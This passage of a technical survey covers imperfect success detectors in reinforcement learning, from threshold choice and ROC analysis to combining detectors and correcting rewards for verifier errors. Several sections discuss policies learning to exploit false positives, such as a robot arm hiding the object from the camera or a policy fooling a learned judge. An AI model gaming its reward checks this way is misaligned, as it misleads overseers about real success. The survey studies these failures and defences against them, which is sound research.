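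| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation of the expert | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with successes removed from the negatives | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Mismatched instructions and completion detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the mislabeled successes raised the success rate by about 38 to 47 points. Ordinary GAIL reached 95% to 99% with 64 times as many demonstrations, so the false negatives did the most harm when demonstrations were scarce. The discriminator can presumably memorize a small set more easily.

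The method in the last row pairs each of the policy's attempts with a randomly chosen wrong instruction, so it doesn't need the simulator's success labels. An attempt that correctly picks up a box almost certainly fails at "go to the yellow key", so it becomes a genuine negative example. But the discriminator could sometimes detect a mismatch without looking at the agent's behavior, such as when the instruction mentions an object that isn't there. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second detector, trained to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut short.

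They also tried using mismatched expert demonstrations as the only negative examples, so the discriminator never saw the policy's attempts. This removed the false negatives but seems to have let the policy exploit false positives. On the hardest task, with the full set of demonstrations, it reached only 53.1%, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Adding the completion detector raised this to 99.6%. The policy's attempts are useful negative examples because they show the discriminator the failures it needs to reject.

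### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, keep the policy's attempts in the training data but don't label them as failures. Instead, they treat them as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. The designer chooses a number η, the assumed share of successes in the mixture. Let *L* be the detector's average loss if we label a set of recordings as failures. Then

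$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{attempts}} - \eta\,L_{\text{demonstrations}}$$

The demonstrations stand in for the policy's successes. Suppose η is 0.3, and the average loss is 0.9 on the policy's attempts and 2.3 on the demonstrations. The successes then account for 0.3 × 2.3 = 0.69 of the 0.9, which leaves 0.21 for the failures. The detector learns to reduce the failures' share of the loss while still recognizing the demonstrations as successes. A large neural network can push the estimate of that share below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so the method limits how far it can fall.

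Xu and Denil tested this on a simulated robot arm, with five runs per method. On a task of lifting a banana-shaped object, the new method learned faster than GAIL and came close to the expert's performance. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, it did much better than GAIL but did not match the expert.

They also checked the detectors on demonstrations that neither had seen in training. As training on the lifting task went on, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of these, so its false negative rate rose even on the expert's own successes. The new detector kept accepting all the demonstrations. Both still rejected nearly all recorded failures.

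The detector rejected nearly everything when η was too low and accepted nearly everything when it was too high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. In principle, η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. The method assumes that the policy's successes look like the demonstrations. If the policy discovers a new way to succeed, the detector may still learn to reject it.

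*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) applies the same idea to a fixed collection of recordings, some of which contain useful expert behavior. It first trains a detector with the correction above, then uses the lowest-scoring recordings as reasonably safe examples of failure. Its results were not sensitive to the assumed share of successes, possibly because the true share stays the same in a fixed collection but changes constantly when the recordings come from a policy in training.

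Language models can run into a similar problem. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a model to answer questions using only expert answers and a critic that had to distinguish them from the model's. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and its verdicts became too noisy for stable training. They therefore showed the critic an expert answer and a model answer side by side and let it call a tie. A tie can earn the model part of the reward, so an answer as good as the expert's can get credit without being mistaken for the expert's.

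This method beat the best alternative that didn't use a verifier by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 points on mathematics problems. On the puzzle, it performed nearly as well as training with a correct verifier. Cai and colleagues found that allowing ties was crucial to performance. They also kept old answers in the critic's training data so that it could still recognize earlier mistakes.

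## Where should the acceptance threshold be set?

If a detector's errors are random, the threshold should be strict when success is rare and lenient when success is common. In practice, small training groups remove most of the benefit of adjusting the threshold this way. If the policy can learn to trigger false positives, a stricter threshold is usually safer no matter how common success is, unless those false positives score higher than real successes.

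### The ROC curve

Many detectors give each attempt a score and accept it if the score reaches a threshold the designer chooses. Each threshold gives one TPR and one FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for all thresholds. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything. An uninformative detector's curve follows the diagonal between these corners, and *J* is the curve's height above that diagonal.

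Lowering the threshold slightly accepts the attempts that scored just below it. If successes are five times as likely as failures to get such a score, TPR rises five times as much as FPR. This ratio is the slope of the curve, and it is called the likelihood ratio of the score, LR(*x*). For a sensible detector it rises with the score, so the curve is steep at strict thresholds and flat at lenient ones.

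### The cost rule

The classical way to choose a threshold is to put a cost on each error. For an attempt with score *x*, the odds of success are *s*/(1 − *s*) × LR(*x*). Accepting it is the cheaper choice if those odds exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. Rearranging gives the rule: accept when

$$\text{LR}(x) > \frac{1-s}{s} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{cost of a false negative}}$$

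If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and 1% of attempts succeed, the likelihood ratio of success to failure must exceed 99 for the detector to accept an attempt. If half of attempts succeed, the ratio only has to exceed 1.

Maximizing *J* means accepting whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, whatever the base rate. This matches the cost rule only if the cost ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*). A designer who maximizes *J* therefore treats a missed success as 99 times as costly as an accepted failure when the base rate is 1%, but treats an accepted failure as nine times as costly as a missed success when the base rate is 90%.

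The rule also helps interpret the thresholds in real robot systems. PAKT's assembly classifiers accept an attempt when the score exceeds 0.85. If that score were an accurate probability for a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 0.85 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 5.7. That ratio suits a base rate of 15% if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Under the same assumptions, VLAW's threshold of 0.8 would suit a base rate of 20%. Both thresholds would be too lenient for a policy that almost never succeeds and stricter than necessary for one that usually does.

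### A worked example

The harm an error does in training is hard to quantify because it depends on what the policy learns from the error. The learning signal in GRPO, *J*/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), can be used instead. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for failures and 2 for successes. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is then $e^{2x-2}$.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | *J* | Signal at a base rate of 50% | Signal at 1% |
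|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.48 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.68 | 1.37 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.48 | 1.09 | 2.92 |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 2.91 |

At a base rate of 50%, the best threshold is 1, which also maximizes *J*. At 1%, the best threshold is about 2.5. The detector then misses more than two thirds of the successes and has less than half the maximum *J*, but its signal is 72% stronger than at a threshold of 1. At 99%, the best threshold is −0.5, where the detector accepts nearly every success and 69% of the failures.

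If a missed success and an accepted failure are equally bad, the classical rule sets the threshold at 3.3 for a base rate of 1%, where the likelihood ratio is 99. GRPO's signal peaks at a lower threshold, where the ratio is about 20. The classical rule would choose that lower threshold if a missed success were about five times as bad as an accepted failure.

### Small groups favor a more lenient threshold

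These signals are calculated for very large groups. At a threshold of 2.5 and a base rate of 1%, the detector accepts fewer than 1% of attempts, so most small groups contain no accepted attempts and the policy learns nothing from them. The next table repeats the calculation for groups of eight.

| Threshold | Attempts accepted | Groups of eight with mixed verdicts | Signal, very large groups | Signal, groups of eight |
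|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 76% | 1.84 | 1.48 |
| 1.25 | 11.2% | 61% | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 45% | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 20% | 2.92 | 1.22 |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 7% | 3.16 | 0.79 |

The best threshold is now about 1.25, where the signal is only 3% stronger than at the threshold that maximizes *J*. A threshold of 2.5 gives about half the signal of a threshold of 1. Discarding groups whose verdicts all match and sampling more, as DAPO does, keeps the batches full, but at 2.5 the policy would have to produce about 14 groups for each one with mixed verdicts.

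### Precision or *J*?

Gupta and Joshi describe an unresolved disagreement about which quantity to maximize. By their account, Plesner and colleagues advise putting precision first, while Rad and colleagues advise maximizing *J* rather than precision alone.

Neither paper supports a simple rule for setting the threshold. In the first version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues advised practitioners to prefer moderate accuracy with high precision. They based this partly on the comparison of two judges described earlier, in which the larger judge's accuracy and precision were both about 15 points higher. In the revised version, they drop the advice and say that the experiments don't establish a general preference, partly because each judge had graded a different policy.

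Different base rates could account for much of the gap in precision. The two policies finished with average test rewards of 0.652 and 0.869. Suppose those were the base rates and both judges had the same error rates, accepting 90% of correct results and 30% of incorrect ones. Precision would then be 85% for the first judge and 95% for the second.

Rad and colleagues, in the January 2026 version of their paper, recommend estimating *J* early, because more computing power can't help if *J* is zero or negative. They also call false positives "especially dangerous" and say that, at the same *J*, a high false positive rate often does more damage. They therefore disagree with the advice on precision less than they seem to.

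The right quantity to maximize also depends on the training method. For filtered imitation, the table gives the factor by which the odds of success grow each round. For the other methods, it gives the signal in very large groups. All values use the same normally distributed scores.

| Method | Quantity to maximize | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the group's mean | *J* | 1 at every base rate |
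| GRPO | *J*/√(*q*(1 − *q*)) | 2.5 at a base rate of 1%, 1 at 50%, −0.5 at 99% |
| MaxRL | *J*/*q* | As strict as possible |
| Filtered imitation | TPR/FPR | As strict as possible |

For MaxRL, *J*/*q* equals (precision − *s*)/(*s*(1 − *s*)), so at a given base rate, maximizing the signal means maximizing precision. This fits Budianu and Bejar's concern about false positives in MaxRL. GRPO falls in between when success is rare. Its signal is proportional to the correlation between the verdict and the true outcome.

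The threshold can only be so strict, because the policy needs some accepted successes to learn from. With 10,000 attempts at a base rate of 1%, a threshold of 1 accepts 84 successes and 1,571 failures, while a threshold of 2.5 accepts 31 successes and about 61 failures. The second set is much better for filtered imitation. At a threshold of 4, precision reaches 88%, but the detector accepts only about one attempt in 3,900, or two or three of the 10,000. GRPO's signal at that threshold is 1.41, lower than at the threshold that maximizes *J*.

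*J* may also measure more than the speed of learning. If detector errors only slowed learning, extra computing power should make up for them, but the accuracy gap persisted when Mitsuhashi and colleagues used more. They added attempts per problem rather than training steps, so longer training might still close the gap.

### What the strict end of the curve can deliver

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how far a verifier can improve a language model's answers without training the model. In rejection sampling, the model keeps answering a question until the verifier's score exceeds a threshold. The method's accuracy is the verifier's precision on that question, and the average number of answers needed is 1/*q*, where *q* is the fraction of answers that score above the threshold. In the worked example at a base rate of 1%, the average is 6 answers at a threshold of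 1, 108 at 2.5 and 342 at 3.

As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end. If the curve starts at the bottom left corner with slope *m*, the limit is

$$\frac{m \cdot s}{m \cdot s + (1-s)}$$

With a slope of 20 and a base rate of 1%, accuracy approaches 17%, no matter how many answers the model writes. Reaching 50% would require a slope of 99. Best-of-*N* sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of *N* answers, has the same limit. The worked example has no such limit because the slope of a normal-score curve grows without bound near the corner, but a real detector may have one.

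Results at lenient thresholds don't reveal this slope. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform identically with few samples, but that with many, one can approach perfect accuracy while the other stops improving. With up to three samples, all the verifiers they tested gave nearly the same best-of-*N* accuracy on one school mathematics question from GSM8K, but their results diverged with more samples. Across the full test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters also gave similar results with few samples, but not with many.

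The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of the whole curve, can hide the same difference. It is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. It determines how much accuracy improves when the model picks the better of two answers instead of writing one, but not what happens when it chooses among thousands. A designer who needs a strict threshold therefore has to test the detector at that threshold, which requires many failed attempts. If the FPR is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 failures will contain only about one false positive.

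Another of their results connects this limit to training. If training rewards every accepted answer equally and includes a KL penalty, the best policy approaches the original policy restricted to its accepted answers as the penalty shrinks toward zero. The restricted policy's success rate is the detector's precision on the original policy's attempts. In the worked example at 1%, that would be 5% with a threshold of 1 and 33% with a threshold of 2.5.

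This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues' conclusion that any positive *J* eventually leads to a perfect policy, but the two analyses assume different errors. Rad and colleagues draw a new error for each attempt. In Dorner and colleagues' model, the same answer always gets the same verdict, so a wrong answer above the threshold is rewarded as much as a right one. *J* therefore determines the direction of learning when errors are random, while precision matters for the final result when errors are persistent.

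Even when errors persist, real training doesn't necessarily end at that limit, because it covers many tasks at once. For example, the leaky unit tests described earlier did little harm.

### Strictness against exploitable false positives

The calculations based on random errors give a lenient threshold once the policy usually succeeds. A lenient threshold is risky if the policy can learn to trigger false positives, because the harm from each one then includes every later repetition. This raises the cost of a false positive in the cost rule, which makes the threshold stricter at every base rate.

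Suppose the special failures from the earlier example, such as a robot arm hiding the object from the camera, have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Each round of filtered imitation multiplies the ratio of these failures to successes by the factor shown in the table.

| Threshold | Special failures centered on 1 | Special failures centered on 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
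| 1 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 1.62 |

If the special failures score lower than real successes on average, they become rarer relative to successes at all three thresholds, and much faster at a strict threshold. At −0.5, the best threshold for random errors when the base rate is 99%, they barely decline.

The second column shows the exception, where the special failures score higher than real successes. Raising the threshold then removes successes faster than these failures, and the exploit spreads more quickly. No threshold solves this problem, so the designer needs a better detector or a second one with different weaknesses.

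Even rare failures of this kind limit how much a stricter threshold can improve precision. Suppose one failure in a thousand gets an extremely high score and the other scores are as in the worked example. At a base rate of 1%, precision rises from 30% at a threshold of 2.5 to about 40% at 3, then falls to 18% at 4. It falls because a threshold of 4 rejects nearly all successes but still accepts all the failures with extremely high scores.

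Huang and colleagues give another theoretical argument for a strict threshold in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They treat the reward for following an instruction as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. Using an earlier result on such estimates, they put an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Overestimating progress can raise one part of this limit, the bias, while underestimating progress leaves the bias unchanged. This supports caution about false positives, but a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the policy will do worse.

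### Changing the threshold by task or over time

A designer could use a strict threshold on hard tasks and a lenient one on easy tasks, or relax the threshold as the policy improves. In the worked example with very large groups, the best threshold is about 2.5 at a base rate of 1%, 1.75 at 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.25 at 90%. At a base rate of 10%, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.75 strengthens the signal by 16%, from 1.63 to 1.90. With groups of eight, the gain is only 3% even at a base rate of 1%, so separate thresholds are hardly worthwhile unless groups are large.

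Relaxing the threshold automatically is also risky because the training system measures only the acceptance rate, not the base rate of true success. If the policy learns to trigger false positives, the acceptance rate rises, and the system may relax the threshold as it would if the policy had really improved. The detector would then accept more failures, which would raise the acceptance rate again. Such a system needs a separate estimate of true success.

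Separate thresholds for each task avoid this problem if the designer sets each one once, using attempts a person has checked. But they would become outdated as the policy improves.

### Passing on the probability

The detector can use its estimated probability of success as the reward instead of turning the score into a yes or no. In very large groups, GRPO's signal is then the average reward of successes minus that of failures, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards. No function of the score gives a stronger signal than an accurate probability.

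| Reward | Signal at a base rate of 50% | Signal at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, threshold 1 | 1.37 | 1.84 |
| Yes or no, best threshold | 1.37 | 3.16 |
| Probability, accurate for a base rate of 50% | 1.48 | 2.16 |
| Probability, accurate for the current base rate | 1.48 | 3.96 |

The advantage depends on the probability being accurate for the task. When 1% of attempts succeed, a detector calibrated on equal numbers of successes and failures assigns failures an average success probability of 22%. Its probabilities then give a weaker signal than a well-chosen threshold.

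Probabilities also change what happens in groups without a success. At a base rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain only failures. A strict yes-or-no detector gives all eight attempts the same verdict in nearly all of these groups, so the policy learns nothing from them. Probabilities almost always differ, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, however small. If eight failures have probabilities between 0.1% and 0.3%, the best-scoring one could get an advantage as high as +2.65, the same as a lone success in a yes-or-no group. The resulting updates are random if the differences are noise, but if the differences reflect something the policy can control, the policy learns to look successful. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep these updates small.

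Huang and colleagues chose a yes-or-no reward because their similarity scores gave partial credit to behavior that didn't follow the instruction. Partial credit can be useful if it reflects real progress, such as a half-open drawer. But a success probability of 50% could mean either that the drawer is half open or that the camera has a poor view.

One kind of probability reward for language models needs no separate detector. The training system measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study this measure had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 on general questions, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. It can under-reward correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Graded signals also did better in the study of majority votes described earlier,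 where weighting answers worked but discarding them did not.

### Combining two detectors

Two detectors can be combined strictly, by requiring both to accept, or leniently, by accepting if either does. Suppose each has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | *J* | Precision at a base rate of 1% | Signal at 1% | Signal at 50% | Signal at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
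| One detector | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 15% | 3.62 | 1.70 | 2.73 |
| Both must accept | 81% | 0.25% | 0.81 | 77% | 7.89 | 1.64 | 2.03 |
| Either may accept | 99% | 9.75% | 0.89 | 9% | 2.89 | 1.79 | 6.55 |

The two rules work like a strict and a lenient threshold on the number of acceptances. Two acceptances multiply the odds of success by 324, while one acceptance and one rejection multiply them by only 1.9. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the classical rule therefore requires both detectors to accept when the base rate of success is 1%, but only one when it is 50%.

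The weak point of requiring two detectors to accept is the assumption that their errors are independent. If each has an FPR of 5% but half of the failures that fool the first also fool the second, the combined FPR is 2.5% instead of 0.25%. At a base rate of 1%, precision is then 25% instead of 77%, provided their errors on successes remain independent.

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes. One study cited by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Methods that account for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks in one study, but in another they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study tested these methods in reinforcement learning. A robot may do better with detectors that use different evidence, such as a camera and a force sensor, because an arm blocking the camera doesn't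 affect the force reading.

Detectors also differ in quality, so their votes can be given different weights. If their errors are independent, the best combined score is the sum of the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) combines more than 30 reward models and language-model judges to choose among answers. On difficult science questions, each was right only 43% to 62% of the time, but their agreement was a much more reliable sign of a correct answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, the paper on Weaver, reports that weighted combinations did significantly better than unweighted ones. These results concern choosing an answer, so they don't show whether a policy trained against the combined score would learn to exploit its errors.

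The choice of rule matters more when the policy can exploit the detectors' errors. If either detector can accept an attempt, the policy only needs to fool the weaker one, whereas if both must accept, it has to fool both with the same attempt. TinyV accepts an answer if either detector does, which suits rule-based checkers because they rarely accept wrong answers. Nearly all the false positives then come from the second detector, which a policy may learn to fool, as happened with the fine-tuned judge described earlier.

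### Detectors that check at every step

A robot's detector needs a much stricter threshold if it checks at every step and ends the attempt at the first acceptance, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. With the scores from the worked example, a threshold of 2 gives an FPR of 2.3% per check. Over 50 independent checks, the detector would accept 68% of failed attempts. A threshold of 3 would reduce this to 7%.

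Another solution is to require two acceptances in a row. At a threshold of 2, a failed attempt has about a 2.5% chance of meeting this requirement during 50 checks. A real success usually lasts for a while, as when a cup stays on a shelf. If it lasts for ten checks, each with a 50% chance of acceptance, the detector has an 86% chance of accepting twice in a row. This rule catches far more successes than a single check at the same threshold, with a similar false positive rate.

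As before, the calculation assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic when the robot isn't moving. Moving the arm away before the second check, or using a second camera, would provide more independent evidence.

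## How can a detector's errors be measured and corrected during training?

To measure a detector's errors, an engineer has to compare its verdicts with more reliable ones from a person, a simulator or an exact check. The resulting error rates help the engineer estimate how often the policy really succeeds and adjust the reward to account for random errors. They aren't enough to fix systematic errors, because fixing those requires some correct verdicts during training or a better detector.

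Training records alone are not enough to measure a detector's errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for false positives. Suppose two tasks use the same detector, but every accepted attempt is right on one task and some are wrong on the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so the attempts, rewards and updates would look the same, and no program could use those records to tell the two cases apart. This is a worst-case result. A language model that can solve the task itself may still notice wrong attempts, but it would be using knowledge from outside the records.

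### Checking rejected attempts too

Checking accepted attempts gives the detector's precision. It can't give the false negative rate, because all the false negatives are among the rejected attempts.

Checking a larger share of accepted attempts than of rejected ones also distorts the error rates. In the first example, the detector accepts 250 of 1,000 attempts. Suppose a reviewer checks all 250 but only 75 of the 750 rejected attempts. On average, the reviewer finds 170 successes and 80 failures among the accepted attempts, and 3 successes and 72 failures among the rejected ones.

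| Quantity | Checked attempts, unweighted | Each checked rejection counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 170/173 = 98% | 170/200 = 85% |
| FPR | 80/152 = 53% | 80/800 = 10% |

The unweighted figures make the detector look much more lenient than it is. Counting each checked rejection ten times gives the right rates, provided the reviewer chose the 75 at random.

In medicine, this distortion is called verification bias. If doctors perform biopsies mainly on patients with a positive screening test, they rarely discover the cancers that the test missed, so the test's sensitivity looks too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a language-model judge looked for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects there, all of which a review of only flagged cases would have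 missed.

When success is rare, random checks of rejected attempts find very few false negatives. With a base rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, only about one rejected attempt in 940 succeeded. Testing the detector on known successes, such as expert demonstrations, takes less work. The rewritten reference answers that Xin used serve the same purpose, and nobody has to review the verdicts. The false negative rate measured this way applies to the policy only if the policy's own successes look similar to the test examples.

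### How many attempts to check

If a detector rejects all of the roughly 300 failures it is tested on, its false positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of rejecting all *n* failures would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops to 5% at *n* = 299. More generally, zero errors in *n* checks gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. Zhu and Kang found no errors in 100 checks of the language-model judge that cleaned their data, and used this reasoning to conclude that its error rate was at most 3%.

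The 300 attempts used to measure the false positive rate must all be failures. A policy with a 20% success rate produces 300 failures in about 375 attempts, but one with a 95% success rate needs about 6,000. Measuring the false negative rate equally well takes 300 successes, which requires about 30,000 attempts if the policy succeeds 1% of the time.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when success is very rare. A random sample can also miss a rare kind of failure that the policy later learns to exploit. If such failures make up 0.1% of all failures, a random sample of 300 failures has only a 26% chance of containing one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend deliberately trying to fool the detector and measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

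El Mansouri and colleagues made their test set artificially. They set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to create failures. They also give a formula for the sample size. To estimate *J* within a fraction δ of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − η, it is enough to check this many successes and this many failures:

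$$m = \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

Halving *J* therefore quadruples the number of checks needed. For one of their reward models, with a *J* of 0.46, the 747 examples of each kind guarantee an error of at most 0.108, or 23.5% of *J*. The formula is conservative by design, and an ordinary 95% interval would be about ±0.045. But neither calculation accounts for how artificial failures differ from the policy's own.

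### Recovering the true success rate

The acceptance rate is *q* = FPR + *J* × *s*, so anyone who knows the error rates can solve for the true success rate:

$$s = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) examines how well it works in COVID-19 antibody surveys, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

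If a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% accepts 14% of a policy's attempts, the estimated success rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10.6%. But nobody knows the error rates exactly, and even a small error in the FPR matters when success is rare. The table shows the range of estimates when the 5% FPR comes from a limited number of checked failures, assuming the other figures are exact.

| Failures checked | Number accepted | 95% interval for the FPR | Estimated success rate |
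|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 3% to 14% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 9% to 12% |

If the measured FPR is off by one percentage point, this estimate changes by about one point, while the same error in the TPR changes it by only 0.1 points. When success is rare, most checks should therefore be of failures.

The estimate becomes unstable when *J* is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. At a *J* of 0.1, a one-point change in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by ten points. The estimate can also be negative if the acceptance rate is below the estimated FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero and calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the data and the error rates.

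A bigger problem in reinforcement learning is that the error rates can change. Suppose the policy learns to trigger false positives, and the FPR rises from 5% to 50% while the true success rate stays at 10%. The detector then accepts 54% of attempts. With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 58%, so the exploit looks like a large improvement.

Using fresh labels avoids this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, which starts from the success rate in a small labeled sample and adjusts it using the detector's verdicts on a much larger one. Suppose a person checks 200 recent attempts and finds that 11% succeeded. The detector accepted 15% of those 200 but 14% of all recent attempts, so the small sample probably had a slightly higher success rate than recent attempts overall. PPI++ adds a fraction of the difference to the 11%, say 0.7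 × (14% − 15%), which gives 10.3%. Changes in the detector's error rates don't bias this estimate, because the labels come from the current policy's attempts, but every new version of the policy needs new labels.

### An unbiased reward

If errors are random, a simple formula turns each verdict into a reward that is correct on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, introduced this correction to reinforcement learning. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is

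$$\hat r = \frac{\text{verdict} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the corrected reward is 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 for an acceptance and −0.05/0.85 = −0.06 for a rejection. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 1 for a true success and 0.05 × 1.12 − 0.95 × 0.06 = 0 for a true failure.

The correction matters most when the detector judges every step. In the earlier example where a robot's rewards add up over 50 steps, the motionless policy earned more than the policy that reached for the cup. With corrected rewards, the motionless policy earns 0 on average and the reaching policy earns 0.6.

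Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still finds the best policy with corrected rewards. But corrected rewards vary more from attempt to attempt, and their variance can grow without limit as *J* approaches zero. The upper bound on the amount of experience needed grows as 1/*J*², so it is 4 times as high at a *J* of 0.5 as at a *J* of 1, and 100 times as high at 0.1.

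On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, another common algorithm, by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. These gains are much larger than those in language-model training, perhaps partly because a game can give rewards throughout an episode.

Wang and colleagues also estimate the error rates without an oracle, by comparing repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation. This works if errors are random and the true reward is always the same, but not if the detector makes the same mistake every time.

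### Correcting group-relative training

In GRPO, correcting the reward does not by itself change the advantages, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the FPR term and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels *J*. If the detector accepts two of eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of +1.73 with or without the correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor as well. They estimate the variance of the true outcomes by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that detector errors would add on average. They then divide by the square root of this estimate.

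In very large groups, this correction restores the learning signal that an error-free detector would give. For the detector above, the signal rises from 3.6 to 10.1 on tasks with a 1% base rate and only from 1.7 to 2.0 on tasks with a 50% base rate, so training again puts more weight on hard tasks. But 85% of the accepted attempts on the hard tasks are failures, and the correction can't distinguish them from successes, so it amplifies those errors too.

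The estimate is also unreliable in small groups. Suppose a detector has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%, and accepts one attempt in a group of eight. The estimated variance is then −0.75, although a variance can't be negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative values with a small positive number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction makes the reward unbiased, as above, and needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR), and weights accepted attempts by +FNR and rejected attempts by −TPR. With an FNR of 10%, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A success then gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average, while a failure gets −0.85, or −*J*, if the false positive rate is 5%. The policy therefore learns by moving away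 from failures. Because the forward correction doesn't divide by *J*, its weights stay small even with a poor detector.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by rechecking some of the rule-based checker's rejections with a small language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. TinyV instead uses such rechecks to overturn individual rejections. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after GRPO has normalized the rewards, because normalization would otherwise cancel them.

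### How much the corrections help

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction on the randomly flipped verdicts described earlier, using the training method that only subtracts the group's mean. The table gives final accuracy without and with the correction.

| Model and test | No errors | *J* = 0.7, uncorrected | *J* = 0.7, corrected | *J* = 0.3, uncorrected | *J* = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
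| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every case, but it usually recovered only part of the performance lost to the errors. For this training method, it just multiplies the reward part of every update by 1/*J*. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The rescaling matters more in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments because they use a KL penalty, and a stronger reward signal moves the policy further despite that penalty. Larger updates might also explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better with errors and the correction than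 with no errors.

With real reward models, the gains on GSM8K were 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of failures, one policy improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other from 8.6% to 8.7%.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The full correction for GRPO gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over the uncorrected runs. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained GRPO with corrected rewards but the ordinary divisor, which by their argument should give the same advantages as no correction. Yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. If the code matched the formulas, two identical methods can differ by more than the full correction gained.

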